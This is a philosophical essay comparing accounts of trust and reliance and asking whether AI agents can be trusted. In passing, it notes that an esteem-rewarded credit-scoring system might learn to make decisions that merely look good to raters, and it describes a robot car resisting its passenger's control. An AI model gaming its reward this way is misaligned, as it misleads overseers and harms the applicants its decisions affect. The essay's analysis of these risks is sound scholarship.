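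Nguyen's account suggests the further reply that trusting oneself is much the same as trusting other people. He takes an example from Hinchman's earlier work on self-trust, in which someone decides in the morning to make a stir-fry and buys the ingredients in the evening. She accepts her earlier decision without reconsidering it, and may no longer remember her reasons. If accepting a conclusion without having the reasons in mind is incompatible with governing oneself, then nobody who relies on memory governs herself.

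A person has good reason to be choosier about trusting other people than about trusting herself. Her memory may be poor, but she knows a good deal about how often it has failed her, and other people may have a motive to mislead her. This is not a reason to trust nobody, which would be impossible anyway. A patient who relies on her doctor also relies on the researchers he has read, the statisticians whose methods they used and the engineers who built their instruments. She couldn't check all of their work in a lifetime.

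The more sensible version of the objection allows her to trust others once she has positive evidence that they are trustworthy. Hinchman and Westlund also reject this version. They think that someone who needs such evidence is not really trusting, and that she can't rely on her own judgement to pick the people who will correct it. But an owner who knows nothing about tax can find out whether an accountant is qualified without judging his advice. She can then let him overrule her on tax, and she seems to trust him when she does.

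Whether a shopkeeper should ask for evidence before trusting someone depends largely on what she would be handing over. If a stranger in the shop tells her that her prices are too low, she loses little by taking the suggestion seriously, and she might learn something. If the same stranger offers to do her books, presuming he is trustworthy could cost her whatever is in the account, so she has good reason to ring his last employer first.

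## Does influence in both directions separate trust from reliance?

If an owner takes her bookkeeper's advice to stop paying the oldest bills first, she has let him influence her. If he takes more care with the account because he sees that she is counting on him, she has influenced him too. Nothing like this happens between the owner and her timer, so influence in both directions may be the extra factor that turns reliance into trust.

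### The argument for mutual influence

The idea is easier to test as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only someone whom my reliance could have moved can betray it.
2. When I trust someone, I let that person's judgement shape what I do.
3. Mere reliance lacks at least one of these two kinds of influence.
4. So influence in both directions is the mark of trust.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no single philosopher seems to have defended all of it. Its first premise draws on what Jones, McGeer and Pettit say about responding to reliance, and its second on what Hinchman, Westlund and Nguyen say about being guided by other people.

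The first premise mentions betrayal but not trust, so the argument also needs Baier's claim that trust, unlike mere reliance, exposes the trustor to betrayal. With this claim, the first two premises imply that both kinds of influence are necessary for trust. The third implies that they are sufficient to turn reliance into trust. Cases of trust without one of the influences, or of both influences without trust, would therefore count against the argument.

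### Who can betray

An alarm clock, which can't betray anyone, fits the first premise, since a sleeper's reliance could never have moved it.

Kelsall supports the premise with a case of betrayal without loss. Sally tells Joanne a dark secret. Joanne passes it on to Arabella, who dies in a car accident before she can spread it. Sally loses nothing, but Joanne has still betrayed her. Kelsall follows Margalit, who thinks the insult in betrayal is the betrayer's indifference to the person betrayed. If so, only someone who could have taken a person's dependence into account can betray that person.

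The words "could have" in the premise cause some difficulty. Suppose the bookkeeper is so callous that nobody's reliance has ever moved him, and he empties the owner's account. Most people would say that he betrayed her. A defender of the premise could reply that he had the capacity to respond to her reliance but never used it. But many people would still call it betrayal if he had never had that capacity, because he understood what he had agreed to do. Perhaps a betrayer needs only to understand that someone has a claim on him, even if he is unable to care about it.

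People can also trust someone who does not know she is being trusted. Baier allows for this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Hawley, in which a girl promises to take her friend home from a party and the friend's parent relies on the promise. If the girl leaves early on her own, she seems to let down the parent as well as the friend. The parent's reliance did not influence her, because she had never thought about it, but it could have if she had. The premise is consistent with this case if it requires only possible influence.

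On that reading, however, the premise separates people from alarm clocks but not trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant satisfies it, because he might well have got out of bed if he had known how many neighbours were setting their clocks by him. Yet his neighbours were merely relying on him, since he could not have betrayed them by sleeping in. The argument therefore depends on its second premise to distinguish trust from reliance.

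### Whose judgement guides the trustor

A traveller who asks a stranger for directions fits the argument well. The stranger stops and thinks about the route because he asked her, and he turns left because she told him to. Baier adds that we trust strangers to say so if they don't know the way, so the traveller is also counting on her to judge whether she knows it.

Kant's neighbours let his walk influence what they did, but they were using his habits, not his opinions. An alarm clock also influences what a sleeper does, though it has no view about when she should get up. Nguyen would accept that she can trust the clock, but only in his sense of trust as an unquestioning attitude.

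The second premise also covers the case of a confidence trickster who asks a tourist for money for a train home. His apparent need moves her, and he watches her reactions closely. But if she suggests that he ask the police for help, he treats her opinion as an obstacle and does not consider whether she is right. He therefore does not let her judgement guide him as a trustor would.

But people also trust others whose judgement doesn't guide them. Baier describes going into dark library stacks after deciding that the few people there look harmless. She trusts them with her safety without consulting them about anything. She also mentions soldiers who put out a white flag and trust the enemy not to fire, though they would be very unlikely to take the enemy's advice.

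A defender could widen the premise to require only that a trustor leave something she cares about to the other person's judgement. This fits Baier's view that trusted people have some discretion. She would be grateful if a stranger in the library stacks shoved her out of the way of falling books, but angry if a stranger grabbed her from behind to teach her to be more careful. She had trusted the people there with her peace and safety at that moment, not with her education. The wider premise also covers the soldiers, since the enemy has to judge whether their surrender is genuine.

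The criterion of influence in both directions may even cover infants. Parents decide when a baby eats and sleeps, and the baby's dependence on them moves them a great deal. Baier calls infant trust partly mutual because parents are vulnerable to their child's power, which is slight at first but keeps growing. Still, she warns that if an account says other trust grows from infant trust, it should not require abilities that infants lack. When a baby accepts milk, it lets its parents decide what is good for it, but only in a very weak sense.

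The wider premise also covers the trickster. He may let the tourist decide how much he needs and where to get the cash, so he too leaves something he cares about to her judgement. The original premise rightly excludes him but wrongly excludes the soldiers and the library user. It is hard to find a reading in between that gets every case right.

### Influence without trust

Negotiators often influence each other without trusting each other. Suppose the shop owner and a coffee supplier haggle over next year's price. Each changes position whenever the other does, but neither believes what the other says, and both insist on penalties in the contract. The argument concerns narrower kinds of influence, so this case is not yet a counterexample. The supplier's threat to sell his coffee elsewhere changes the owner's options, but she does not let his judgement guide hers. Her need for coffee also affects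 him, but only by encouraging him to charge more.

In a better counterexample, robbers force a doctor at gunpoint to treat their wounded friend. They know nothing about wounds, so they do whatever he tells them. The patient's need moves the doctor, and he would have helped without the gun. Both kinds of influence are present, but the robbers do not trust the doctor, because they are relying on his fear.

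The obvious repair is to require that a trustor count on her reliance to move the other person. The robbers don't do this, even though their need does move the doctor. On this stronger version, someone trusts another person when she counts on her reliance to move that person and treats that person's judgement as a possible correction to her own. This excludes the robbers, the negotiators, the trickster and Kant's neighbours, but includes the traveller and an owner who takes her bookkeeper's advice.

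It also excludes the infant, the soldiers, and the parent of the girl at the party. The parent counts on a promise made to someone else, and the driver does not know that the parent is relying on her.

### Goodwill and self-interest

Baier herself defines trust only by what the trustor relies on, which is another person's good will. She contrasts it with the reliance of comedians, advertisers and blackmailers, who depend on how other people react but do not thereby trust them.

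Two cases in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'* (Kelsall 2022) show why motives seem to matter. In the first, Charlie keeps John's secret only because John is rich and well connected. If John found out, he would be hurt and would hesitate to trust Charlie again, even though the secret was never at risk. In the second, Dracula's servant Renfield will always try to obey his master, out of fear and a desire for immortality. The kindly Van Helsing might desert his friends in some unlikely circumstances, but he still seems more trustworthy than Renfield.

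The main objection is that trust neither requires good will nor follows from relying on it. De Fine Licht and Brülde (2021), in *On Defining “Reliance” and “Trust”*, argue that a passenger can trust a cab driver who dislikes her to take her to the right place. A trickster, on the other hand, relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Jones's early account added that a trustor expects the other person to respond to being counted on, but the trickster expects that too. Zac Cogley's better reply is that a trustor must believe that the other person *owes* her good will, which the trickster does not believe. The problem with this reply is that it also excludes infants, who have no idea of what people owe each other.

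Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account starts from self-interest. It holds that a trustworthy person wants his relationship with the trustor to continue, and so treats her interests as part of his own. This fits an owner and a supplier who know little about each other except that both want to go on doing business, but not the traveller, whom the stranger will probably never see again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious problem for Hardin's account. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. The women have an interest in not being the objects of these daydreams, but since they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore that interest and still look after enough of their other interests to keep them. On Hardin's account he is trustworthy, which the women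 would surely deny if they knew his motive.

A defender could rightly say that people trust each other with particular things, so the women might trust him to pay their wages on time without trusting him to respect them. But if they learned why he employed them, they would probably say that they could count on their wages but no longer say that they trusted him, even about money.

### The participant stance

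Drawing on P. F. Strawson, Richard Holton says that a trustor takes a "participant stance" towards the trustee, treating him as responsible for what he does. When she relies on him from this stance, she is ready to feel betrayed if he fails her. Nobody reasonably takes this stance towards an alarm clock, and Kant's neighbours did not take it towards him when they relied on him to tell the time.

Hawley objects that people can take this stance towards someone they rely on but do not trust in the matter at hand. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night, and treat her as a responsible person, without trusting her to do it. He may know that she does not want dinner to become a matter of trust between them. If she stopped cooking, he might go hungry but would not need to feel betrayed.

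Cogley argues that the participant stance does not solve the trickster problem either. One possible reason is that a swindler who has spent months deceiving a victim can treat her as a responsible adult and resent her if she changes her mind at the last minute. He has no right to resent her, but the stance alone does not seem to require one.

The best reply is Margaret Urban Walker's version of the view, in which a trustor expects people to act as they should, not only as they probably will. Hawley's partner has no such expectation about dinner, and the swindler is not entitled to one. But this reply requires an explanation of when someone is entitled to such an expectation, which Hawley thinks accounts like Walker's tend to lack.

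### Commitment

Hawley's own answer is that trusting someone means believing he has a commitment and relying on him to meet it. Hawley has made no commitment to cook, so her partner does not trust her to. The girl who promised to take her friend home has one, and it doesn't matter that she made it to somebody else. Commitments can also be implicit. According to Metapsychology's review of Hawley's book *How To Be Trustworthy*, many come from social conventions and mutual expectations. A stranger who gives directions to the station, for example, commits herself to telling the truth.

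On Hawley's account, someone can be trustworthy whatever his motive for keeping a commitment, so Charlie counts as trustworthy even though he only wants John's money and connections. Kelsall defends her by pointing out that trust always occurs within a relationship, which determines whether a particular motive is needed. John trusts Charlie as a friend, and friends owe each other good will. A voter who trusts a politician need only believe that she is committed to public service, for whatever reason. This seems a good reply, though it uses the relationship to explain much of what Hawley explained by commitment.

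Andrew Kirton's counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder to answer. A sailor was struggling in the water after his ship had sunk, and the navy men who came to the rescue had a duty to save the officers first. Since the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats, the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore this duty, the opposite of what they were committed to doing. The rescuers saved the officers first, the sailor nearly drowned, and he felt that they had betrayed him.

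Hawley could say that the rescuers also had an implicit commitment to save whoever was in most danger. But if people acquire commitments that easily, it becomes hard to say when they lack one. Mutual influence more naturally explains why the sailor felt betrayed. The rescuers could see how badly the men in the water depended on them, but this did not move them enough to change their plans.

### Accountability

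De Fine Licht and Brülde's accountability view has two conditions for trusting someone to do something. First, the trustor must rely on him, meaning she thinks he will probably do it because he has the competence, motivation and opportunity. Second, she must rely on him because she judges that he believes he has a moral obligation to do it, or a responsibility to care about it.

In their example, a parent trusts a babysitter to keep a child safe, fed and happy because the parent thinks she regards this as her responsibility. The view explains why people blame those who break their trust. It also explains why we don't trust people we force to help us, since we don't expect them to see helping as their responsibility. And it separates trust from mere readiness to blame. A passenger may think that a cab driver has a duty to drive safely but doesn't recognize it. She would blame him for a crash,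 but she does not trust him.

The trickster is also a problem for De Fine Licht and Brülde's definition. Suppose he picks the tourist because she looks like someone who believes that people ought to help strangers in trouble. He judges that she is able and willing to pay his fare, and that she will pay it because she will think she is morally obliged to. He then meets both conditions in the definition. De Fine Licht and Brülde could exclude him by requiring the trustor to share the trustee's belief about the obligation. They think that most trustors do share it, but they leave out this requirement because they think some do not.

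Infants are also a difficulty, since they have no views about anyone's sense of responsibility. De Fine Licht and Brülde recognise a second form of trust, in which one person trusts another in general because he thinks she cares about him. That is closer to how a child trusts its mother, but it still requires a judgement that a newborn can't make.

### The accounts compared

The table shows whether each main case would count as trust under each account. The column for mutual influence uses the stronger version of that argument, and the trickster case is the one in which the trickster chose a dutiful tourist.

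| Case | Usual verdict | Mutual influence | Goodwill | Encapsulated interest | Participant stance | Commitment | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kant's neighbours | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trickster and tourist | No | No | Yes | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Wary negotiators | No | No | No | Perhaps | No | After they sign | No |
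| Infant and parent | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Stranger giving directions | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parent relying on a promise to a child | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the accounts agree about the alarm clock and Kant, so those cases don't help us choose between the accounts. The negotiators are an awkward case for Hawley. Once they have signed, each believes that the other has a commitment and relies on him to meet it. On her account, they trust each other even if both are counting on the penalties to make the other comply, because she does not require either to expect the commitment to motivate the other.

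Mutual influence is the only account in the table strict enough to exclude every case that most people would not call trust. That strictness also excludes two of the three cases that people usually do call trust.

### Necessary, sufficient or typical

Trust does not require mutual influence. An infant is a counterexample, and so is a parent who relies on a promise to a child, unless we are prepared to say that neither really trusts anyone.

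One of Kelsall's cases against treating trust as reliance also suggests that trust doesn't require mutual influence. Sarah thinks that her friends Tom and Anna would be equally good at looking after her cat. She asks Tom because he lives on her street, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't trust Anna. Sarah isn't relying on Anna, so Anna has no reliance to respond to. Kelsall therefore distinguishes trust, which is the belief that someone would keep a commitment if one relied on her, from "trusting reliance", which is relying on her to keep it. Mutual influence is at most a feature of trusting reliance.

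Kelsall's distinction also weakens the link between trust and betrayal, on which the first premise depends. After Susan has an affair, her husband Sam decides to stay and not check up on her, though he still doubts that she will be faithful. If she cheats again, she betrays him, but Kelsall denies that he trusts her yet. Kelsall points to studies in which people whose partners had been unfaithful said they stayed for their family or their faith, not out of trust. McGeer would say that Sam does trust Susan, since he relies on her despite his doubts. Kelsall's description seems closer to how people talk about such marriages, in which trust returns slowly, if at all.

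Mutual influence is also not sufficient for trust if it only has to occur, as the robbers' doctor shows. The stronger version may be sufficient. If an owner counts on her reliance to influence her bookkeeper, and takes his judgement seriously enough to let it correct hers, it is hard to see what more trusting him would require. Her trust can be limited to some matters, and he need not trust her in return. He may let her needs influence him while doubting that she will pay him on time.

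De Fine Licht and Brülde say that a definition of trust should fit ordinary speech and capture what people value about trust, though they accept that perhaps no definition can meet every such demand. Requiring mutual influence conflicts with ordinary speech, in which babies and surrendering soldiers can trust without it. The requirement fits better with what people value in their closest and longest-lasting relationships. Mutual influence is best understood as typical of the fullest kind of trust, in which the trustor can be corrected and the trustee knows that someone is counting on him.

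People can grow into this kind of trust. Baier describes how a child who once depended entirely on its parents may come to trust them, and be trusted by them, almost as an equal as they near the dependence of old age. A forty-year-old daughter who asks her father whether to sell her house, and manages his medicines because he can no longer keep track of them, is open to his judgement and responsive to his need. She was neither at a week old, though she presumably trusted him then too.

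## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

The shop owner's AI agent makes decisions, so it resembles her bookkeeper more than her timer. But it is also a product she rents from a company, and like the timer it has no family to support and no job to lose. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which say that the technology should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Some philosophers think technology cannot be trustworthy.

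### The case for mere reliance

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) lists five conditions for trust: confidence in someone, belief in their competence, vulnerability to them, the possibility of betrayal, and the expectation that they will act from good will or commitment. Ryan grants that AI can meet the first three, but argues that it can't betray anyone and isn't motivated by good will or commitment.

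The rational account, as Ryan calls it, treats trust as only a kind of prediction. It drops the last two conditions, so the owner can trust her agent in this sense. Ryan thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust, and would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

Ryan supports the claim about betrayal with an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines riding in a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take over the car. He feels let down, but admits that calling this a betrayal would be unfair, since the robot's software didn't allow it to do anything else.

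This example is weaker than it looks, because a human chauffeur who refused for the same reason would probably not have betrayed Tavani either. A better example would be the robot recording its passengers' conversations and selling them to a newspaper, which would clearly be a betrayal if a person did it. Most people would blame whoever programmed the robot to do this, which supports Ryan's conclusion.

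Ryan argues that the motive of good will requires caring, and that nothing matters to a system that feels nothing, even if programmers have given it goals and emotional-looking responses. Ryan also argues that the motive of commitment requires someone whom it makes sense to blame and who can see when to break a trust. For example, if a man's friend confides that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, the man should go to the police.

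The argument about good will works only if trust requires good will, and a passenger can apparently trust a cab driver who dislikes her. The argument about commitment is harder to answer. It assumes that there is nothing an AI system ought to do, which Kelp and Simion (2025) dispute. They point out that a heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should beat, even though we don't blame it when it fails. AI systems also have functions, so there are facts about what they should do.

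This seems true, but it is also true of the timer, which should switch off the lights at eight. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that their account extends easily to all AI systems. He thinks it works well for a system that diagnoses cancer, whose function is to represent something about the patient, but faces problems with systems whose functions are not representational. An agent that pays bills may be such a system.

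Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches Ryan's conclusion by asking what trust is for. Drawing on Jones and Simpson, he argues that trust makes people less vulnerable when they depend on others, because being counted on motivates a trustworthy person in a way that it does not motivate a machine. *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares AI systems to cars. Expecting a car not to break down does not make it more reliable. Similarly, trusting YouTube does not improve its recommendations.

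One could object that people also trust dogs and hospitals, which are not human. Al replies that these can respond to trust. A trustworthy dog responds to its owner's trust, and without that response it would be like a parrot that talks on command. A hospital can respond through its staff, and Al holds that if the staff were indifferent to their patients' trust, the hospital would not be trustworthy even if it gave perfect care. This last claim is hard to accept, because a patient who knew that the staff always kept their commitments out of professional pride might well say that she trusted them. Hawley would agree with her, and the earlier cases against mutual influence also suggest that trust does not require a response from the trustee.

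The claim about YouTube also needs some care. A viewer who watches whatever the site suggests gives it more data, which changes what it suggests next. But the suggestions would change in the same way if she had left the room with the videos playing. The system responds to a record of viewing, whereas Al has in mind a response to the fact that she is depending on it.

### Choosing what "trust" should cover

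Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, takes a different approach to the dispute by asking which concept of trust it would be best to have. People can decide, up to a point, what their words cover, as astronomers did in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. Viehoff compares "agential" accounts, on which people can trust only things with the advanced capacities of an agent, with "non-agential" ones, such as Nguyen's, on which they can also trust a rope.

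He judges them by how well they distinguish trust from reliance, help to explain why people act and cooperate as they do, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and leave room for distrust. He finds that each kind of account can do all four in its own way. The owner can use an agential account to work out whether she can motivate someone by relying on him, and a non-agential one to work out whether she has stopped checking something, which is also useful to know.

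Each account has a drawback. On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trusted him if they set their clocks by him without questioning it, even though he had promised them nothing. Agential accounts do little to distinguish trying out a new gadget from building one's working life around it, since they count both as mere reliance.

Viehoff's treatment of betrayal is less convincing. He points out that failures of trust don't always provoke a feeling as strong as betrayal. If a student misses an online meeting that he trusted her to attend, he is only slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow fails in the middle of a concert feels something worse than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that both cases involve a sudden reversal of expectations, and that a concept of trust needs to preserve only this. But a freak hailstorm also reverses expectations, so this criterion doesn't distinguish wrongs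 from bad luck, which Baier's test was meant to separate.

In practice people mix the two concepts, and this worries the sceptics. Ryan and Al fear that people who speak of trusting software will still associate trust with loyalty and responsibility, and so will blame the software for failures that are its makers' fault. Viehoff replies that the confusion may be rarer than this suggests. He cites research by Malle and Ullman, in which people willing to rate an AI system's trustworthiness were no more likely to hold it fully responsible for its actions.

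Viehoff's main argument is about distrust. If people can't trust AI, they can't distrust it either, and can only decline to rely on it. Viehoff thinks this would be a loss, because distrust allows for anger and resentment. These may be useful attitudes towards technology that is hard to understand and that large companies more or less force people to use. Openly distrusting a product might also push its designers to meet a higher standard, much as parents hope to make a teenager more responsible by trusting her.

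Al could answer that people can distrust the companies. If a bank's software rejects a loan application for no good reason, the applicant can distrust the bank and direct her anger at someone who can do something about it. Viehoff's argument is stronger when she can't tell whether the bank, the firm that sold it the software or the firm that supplied the data is at fault, because she may then have only the software to distrust.

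### Giving a system discretion

Viehoff has some sympathy for a more moderate account, which Philip Nickel developed for AI in medicine. According to Nickel, people trust something when they are disposed to give it discretion over something they value, and expect that it will do its job and that it should. In their survey of the dispute, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) illustrate this with a doctor who lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She expects the system to work as it ought to, but the people who designed and developed it have the moral obligation to make sure that it does.

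Unlike other ways of including AI, this account has the advantage of distinguishing the agent from the timer. The owner expects both to work and thinks they should, but she gives discretion only to the agent. So on Nickel's account, she can trust the agent but not the timer.

Durán and Pozzi object that it is unclear who or what is being trusted. If the designers must answer for the system's failures, perhaps the doctor trusts the designers rather than the system. Viehoff similarly suggests that a phone owner who feels betrayed by the engineer who designed the phone was trusting the engineer, not the phone.

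The objection shows that the doctor has two attitudes. She has given the system discretion, which she did not give to the engineers, who have never seen her patients. And she holds the engineers responsible, which she can't do with the system. With a human colleague, she would direct both attitudes at the same person. We can call the first attitude "trust" if we remember that the second is directed at the engineers, but this is easy to forget because the word usually covers both.

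### Could engineers build a trustee?

Al assumes that AI can't respond to trust. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, considers how engineers might build a system that does. He begins by answering four kinds of sceptic.

One sceptic says that people merely rely on AI. Chen replies that "merely" is less plausible than it was in the 1990s, because people now build so many plans around AI and are so vulnerable when it fails. He concedes that vulnerability can't be enough for trust, because people are vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them.

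Chen therefore needs to answer a second sceptic, who says that AI systems lack intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Chen argues that AI systems have at least derived intentionality, which they get from the purposes of the people who make and use them. A map is about a town in this way because somebody drew it to show the town. But a timer's dial also has derived intentionality, so this property doesn't distinguish AI systems from timers. Chen also suggests, following Terrell Bynum, that a computer with sensors and the right sort of history could have rudimentary states of its own that are about the world. That would distinguish some systems from timers, but having such states falls far short of having good will.

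Durán and Pozzi describe a related attempt by Starke and colleagues, who credit AI with a minimal kind of agency. They model this agency on a type of door key once used in Berlin, which a resident could not take out of the lock until he had locked the door. The key was an agent in the sense that it helped to keep the building secure. By that standard, the timer is an agent too. Durán and Pozzi ask whether such slight agency could support the expectations that people have of someone they trust, and it is hard to see how it could.

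Chen's third sceptic regards AI systems as neutral tools, so that only their users can deserve trust. Chen replies that people build these systems for particular ends, which makes them less neutral than they appear. The fourth sceptic thinks distrust should be the normal attitude to AI because, for example, courts have predicted reoffending with programs that were biased against marginalised groups. Chen partly agrees. He thinks distrust is healthy where governments use AI for mass surveillance, but less so where they use it well.

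On the engineering side, Chen rejects giving robots smiling or babyish faces, which people tend to trust, because this does nothing to make the robots more trustworthy. He suggests instead making people's esteem part of the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to choose those that bring more reward. This adapts Pettit's idea that a desire for others' good opinion can make people live up to trust.

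His example is a system that scores applicants for credit. Lenders who use it, along with interested third parties such as economists and government agencies, would rate its decisions as people rate hotels. The ratings could count for more if they came from people who were themselves well regarded. If person *i* gives a rating *eᵢ* and has a weight *wᵢ*, one simple way to combine the ratings is a weighted average:

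E = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose two lenders each give the system 9 out of 10, and a regulator, whose score counts three times as much as a lender's, gives it 4. E is then (9 + 9 + 12)/5, or 6. To do much better, the system would have to satisfy the regulator too.

Chen acknowledges that systems sometimes collect a reward without doing what their designers wanted. Here, a system might learn to make decisions that look good to the raters, as a bookkeeper with Gyges' ring would. Chen's examples of raters also do not include the applicants, although they have the most to lose from a bad decision and the least choice about depending on the system.

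Chen's own definition raises a more basic difficulty. He says that responding to trust requires a conscious awareness that someone is counting on you. If his method worked, it could produce a system that acts as a trust-responsive person would, but nothing in the reward supplies that awareness. He also offers a more cautious reading of his proposal, in which people should look for trustworthiness in an AI "ecosystem" of companies, researchers, users and software.

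### Trusting the people behind the system

On the cautious reading, Chen's view is close to his opponents'. Margit Sutrop holds that people who speak of trusting AI really mean trusting the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Al agrees, since those people can respond to trust and, if blamed, do better next time. Tumminelli, Caltagirone and colleagues (2025) locate trustworthiness in a network in which people still play a fundamental part, rather than in the artefact alone.

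Buechner and Tavani had argued that if people can trust a network, they can trust the software in it. Their examples include an eBay auction and a flight with bad service, after which a passenger can reasonably resent the airline and not just its staff. Ryan replies that resentment of the airline as a whole gives no reason to think the passenger trusted any particular part of it, human or artificial. Someone who bids on eBay can trust the company to deal with fraud while only relying on its website to work.

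This is a sensible way to talk about most software, but it is less satisfactory when a system does things its makers did not foresee. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what they do to be fairly answerable for it. Ryan replies that companies choose to release these products, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He thinks that if being answerable makes companies slower to release products, they should be slower.

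Ryan is persuasive about who should pay for the damage, but a company can owe the owner money without having betrayed her. Suppose the company tested its agent thoroughly and warned her about the failures it knew of, and the agent then failed in a way that nobody had seen before. The company may owe her money, just as an employer may have to pay for an employee's honest mistake, but it has not broken her trust. So whether a company is trustworthy doesn't settle whether its agent is reliable, and even a careless company can sell an agent that happens to work. The owner's trust in the company is some evidence about the agent, but she still needs evidence about the agent itself.

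It can also be hard to say whom she should trust. If her agent pays £900 to a fraudster because of a forged invoice, the firm that trained the language model can say that it only supplied a component. The firm that built the agent can blame the model, the bank can say that it followed a valid instruction, and all three can point out that she told the agent only to "pay the suppliers". Her reliance cannot move these firms as it might move a bookkeeper, because they have never heard of her. They can respond to customers in general, and they can make and keep commitments. Hawley's account of trust therefore fits her dealings with them better than Jones's does.

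The agent does not face the pressures that keep most people fairly honest. A bookkeeper who steals can lose his job, reputation and liberty, and even a careless one has to answer to the owner. The owner can stop using the agent, and its developer can retrain it, but the agent has no reason to dread either. It can produce a fluent apology without losing anything. Any pressure has to fall on the companies instead, and it will be only as strong as contracts, courts, regulators and competitors make it.

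In a 2023 essay, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier distinguished interpersonal trust, which people have in those they know because of their morals and reputation, from social trust, which depends on laws and security technology that make strangers predictable enough to deal with. Licences and cameras, for example, let a passenger get into a stranger's taxi without knowing the driver's character. Schneier warned that people would confuse the two when dealing with AI, and would treat a service as a friend because it talks like one. The shop owner can avoid this mistake by asking the same questions about her agent as she would about a bank, such as who will refund her, and by giving no weight to its pleasant manner.

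### When reliance is justified

Even if the owner can only rely on her agent, she still has to decide when to do so. Durán and Pozzi describe two approaches. One is transparency, which means finding out how a system produces its results. The other is computational reliabilism, whose supporters accept that the system is a black box and ask whether it gives good results more often than not. To judge this, they look at how well it does in technical tests, whether its makers followed sound scientific practice, and whether its results have survived scrutiny by other experts.

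Transparency can be less helpful than it sounds. Durán and Pozzi discuss a program that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Someone could learn exactly which facial features it used and still have no reason to believe its results. But reliabilism has weaknesses too. A system that correctly diagnoses nearly every patient still counts as reliable after it tells one cancer patient that she is healthy, and it is unclear whether her doctors should go on using it as before. People also seldom have every kind of evidence, so they may give too much weight to the few kinds they have, as an owner might if the only evidence available were the company's own test results.

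In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) thinks the debate should start from reliance. He finds it disheartening that philosophers are still arguing about whether AI can be trusted, and notes that experiments on the subject have also produced inconsistent results. He proposes that reliance on AI should be efficient, based on what the system can actually do, and appropriate, which in decision-making depends on how well the person and the system perform together.

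Trust then measures how well reliance meets the second standard. Suppose two shop owners use the same agent, both with good reason. One spends an hour a week checking its payments and the other spends five minutes, but they otherwise gain equally from it. The second owner's reliance is more efficient, so in Ferrario's sense she trusts the agent more. On this view, trust is a property of reliance that comes in degrees, and all reliance has some of it.

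The proposal gives researchers something to measure and keeps the old link between trusting and not checking. An owner does not count as trusting merely because she is too lazy to check, since her reliance has to be appropriate before its efficiency matters. But the proposal leaves no room for betrayal, and the shop's timer, which nobody has checked for years, may well count as the thing the owner trusts most. Ferrario seems willing to accept this, and suggests that trust may turn out to be less important in people's dealings with AI than they had thought or hoped. That view is reasonable for someone designing an experiment, but an owner who wants to know whether anyone has wronged her will need another concept.

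### What language-model agents change

Ryan and Al both confined their claims to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. A language-model agent does not fit this description well, since the same agent can pay bills, write to a landlord and explain a tax form. This versatility does not give it feelings or make it appropriate to blame, so most of Ryan's argument still applies. Al's argument is easier to challenge, because it depends on the factual claim that trusting a system does not change what it does.

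A language model's output depends on the text it receives, so telling an AI agent that you are counting on it can change what it does, whereas telling a car cannot. Suppose the owner tells her agent that she will be travelling until Monday and that her staff's wages must go out on Friday. The agent might then hold back a payment that would leave the account short, or compare a supplier's new bank details with the old ones before sending any money. If it does this because of what she told it, her reliance has made her less vulnerable, which Al says is the purpose of trust.

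The agent reacts to an input, but so does the bookkeeper when she tells him the same thing, so any difference between them must lie in what the reaction depends on. Someone who treats reliance as a reason responds to the fact that a person depends on him, however he learns of it, and weighs that fact against others. Something that reacts only to a form of words will respond to those words even when nobody depends on it, and will fail to respond to dependence when the words are absent.

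Experiments could tell these apart by giving the agent a job, such as bookkeeping, in which extra care takes extra steps, and then varying the information it has about how the owner is relying on it. Adding a plea to a quiz question and counting the right answers would not work, because the right answer is the same whether or not anyone is relying on it. In one version, the agent would receive no plea, only a calendar showing that the owner is away and that wages are due. In another, she would say that she is counting on it but will check every payment herself before it goes out. In a third, she would be counting on it to hide a payment from the tax office. A good bookkeeper would take particular care in the first case, have less need to in the second, and refuse in the third. McGeer and Pettit's demand for a durable capacity suggests repeating the test when her message is weeks old and buried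 in the agent's records.

An agent that passed would be responding to reliance itself. Al's objection would no longer apply, and his own view of what trust is for would give some reason to call the owner's attitude trust. Chen would still ask whether the agent was conscious of being counted on, and Ryan whether it cared or could be responsible, and no test of this kind could settle these questions. It would not matter much that a company had trained the agent to behave this way, since a bookkeeper's honesty may also come from his upbringing, but the training would be a good reason to use test cases the company had not seen.

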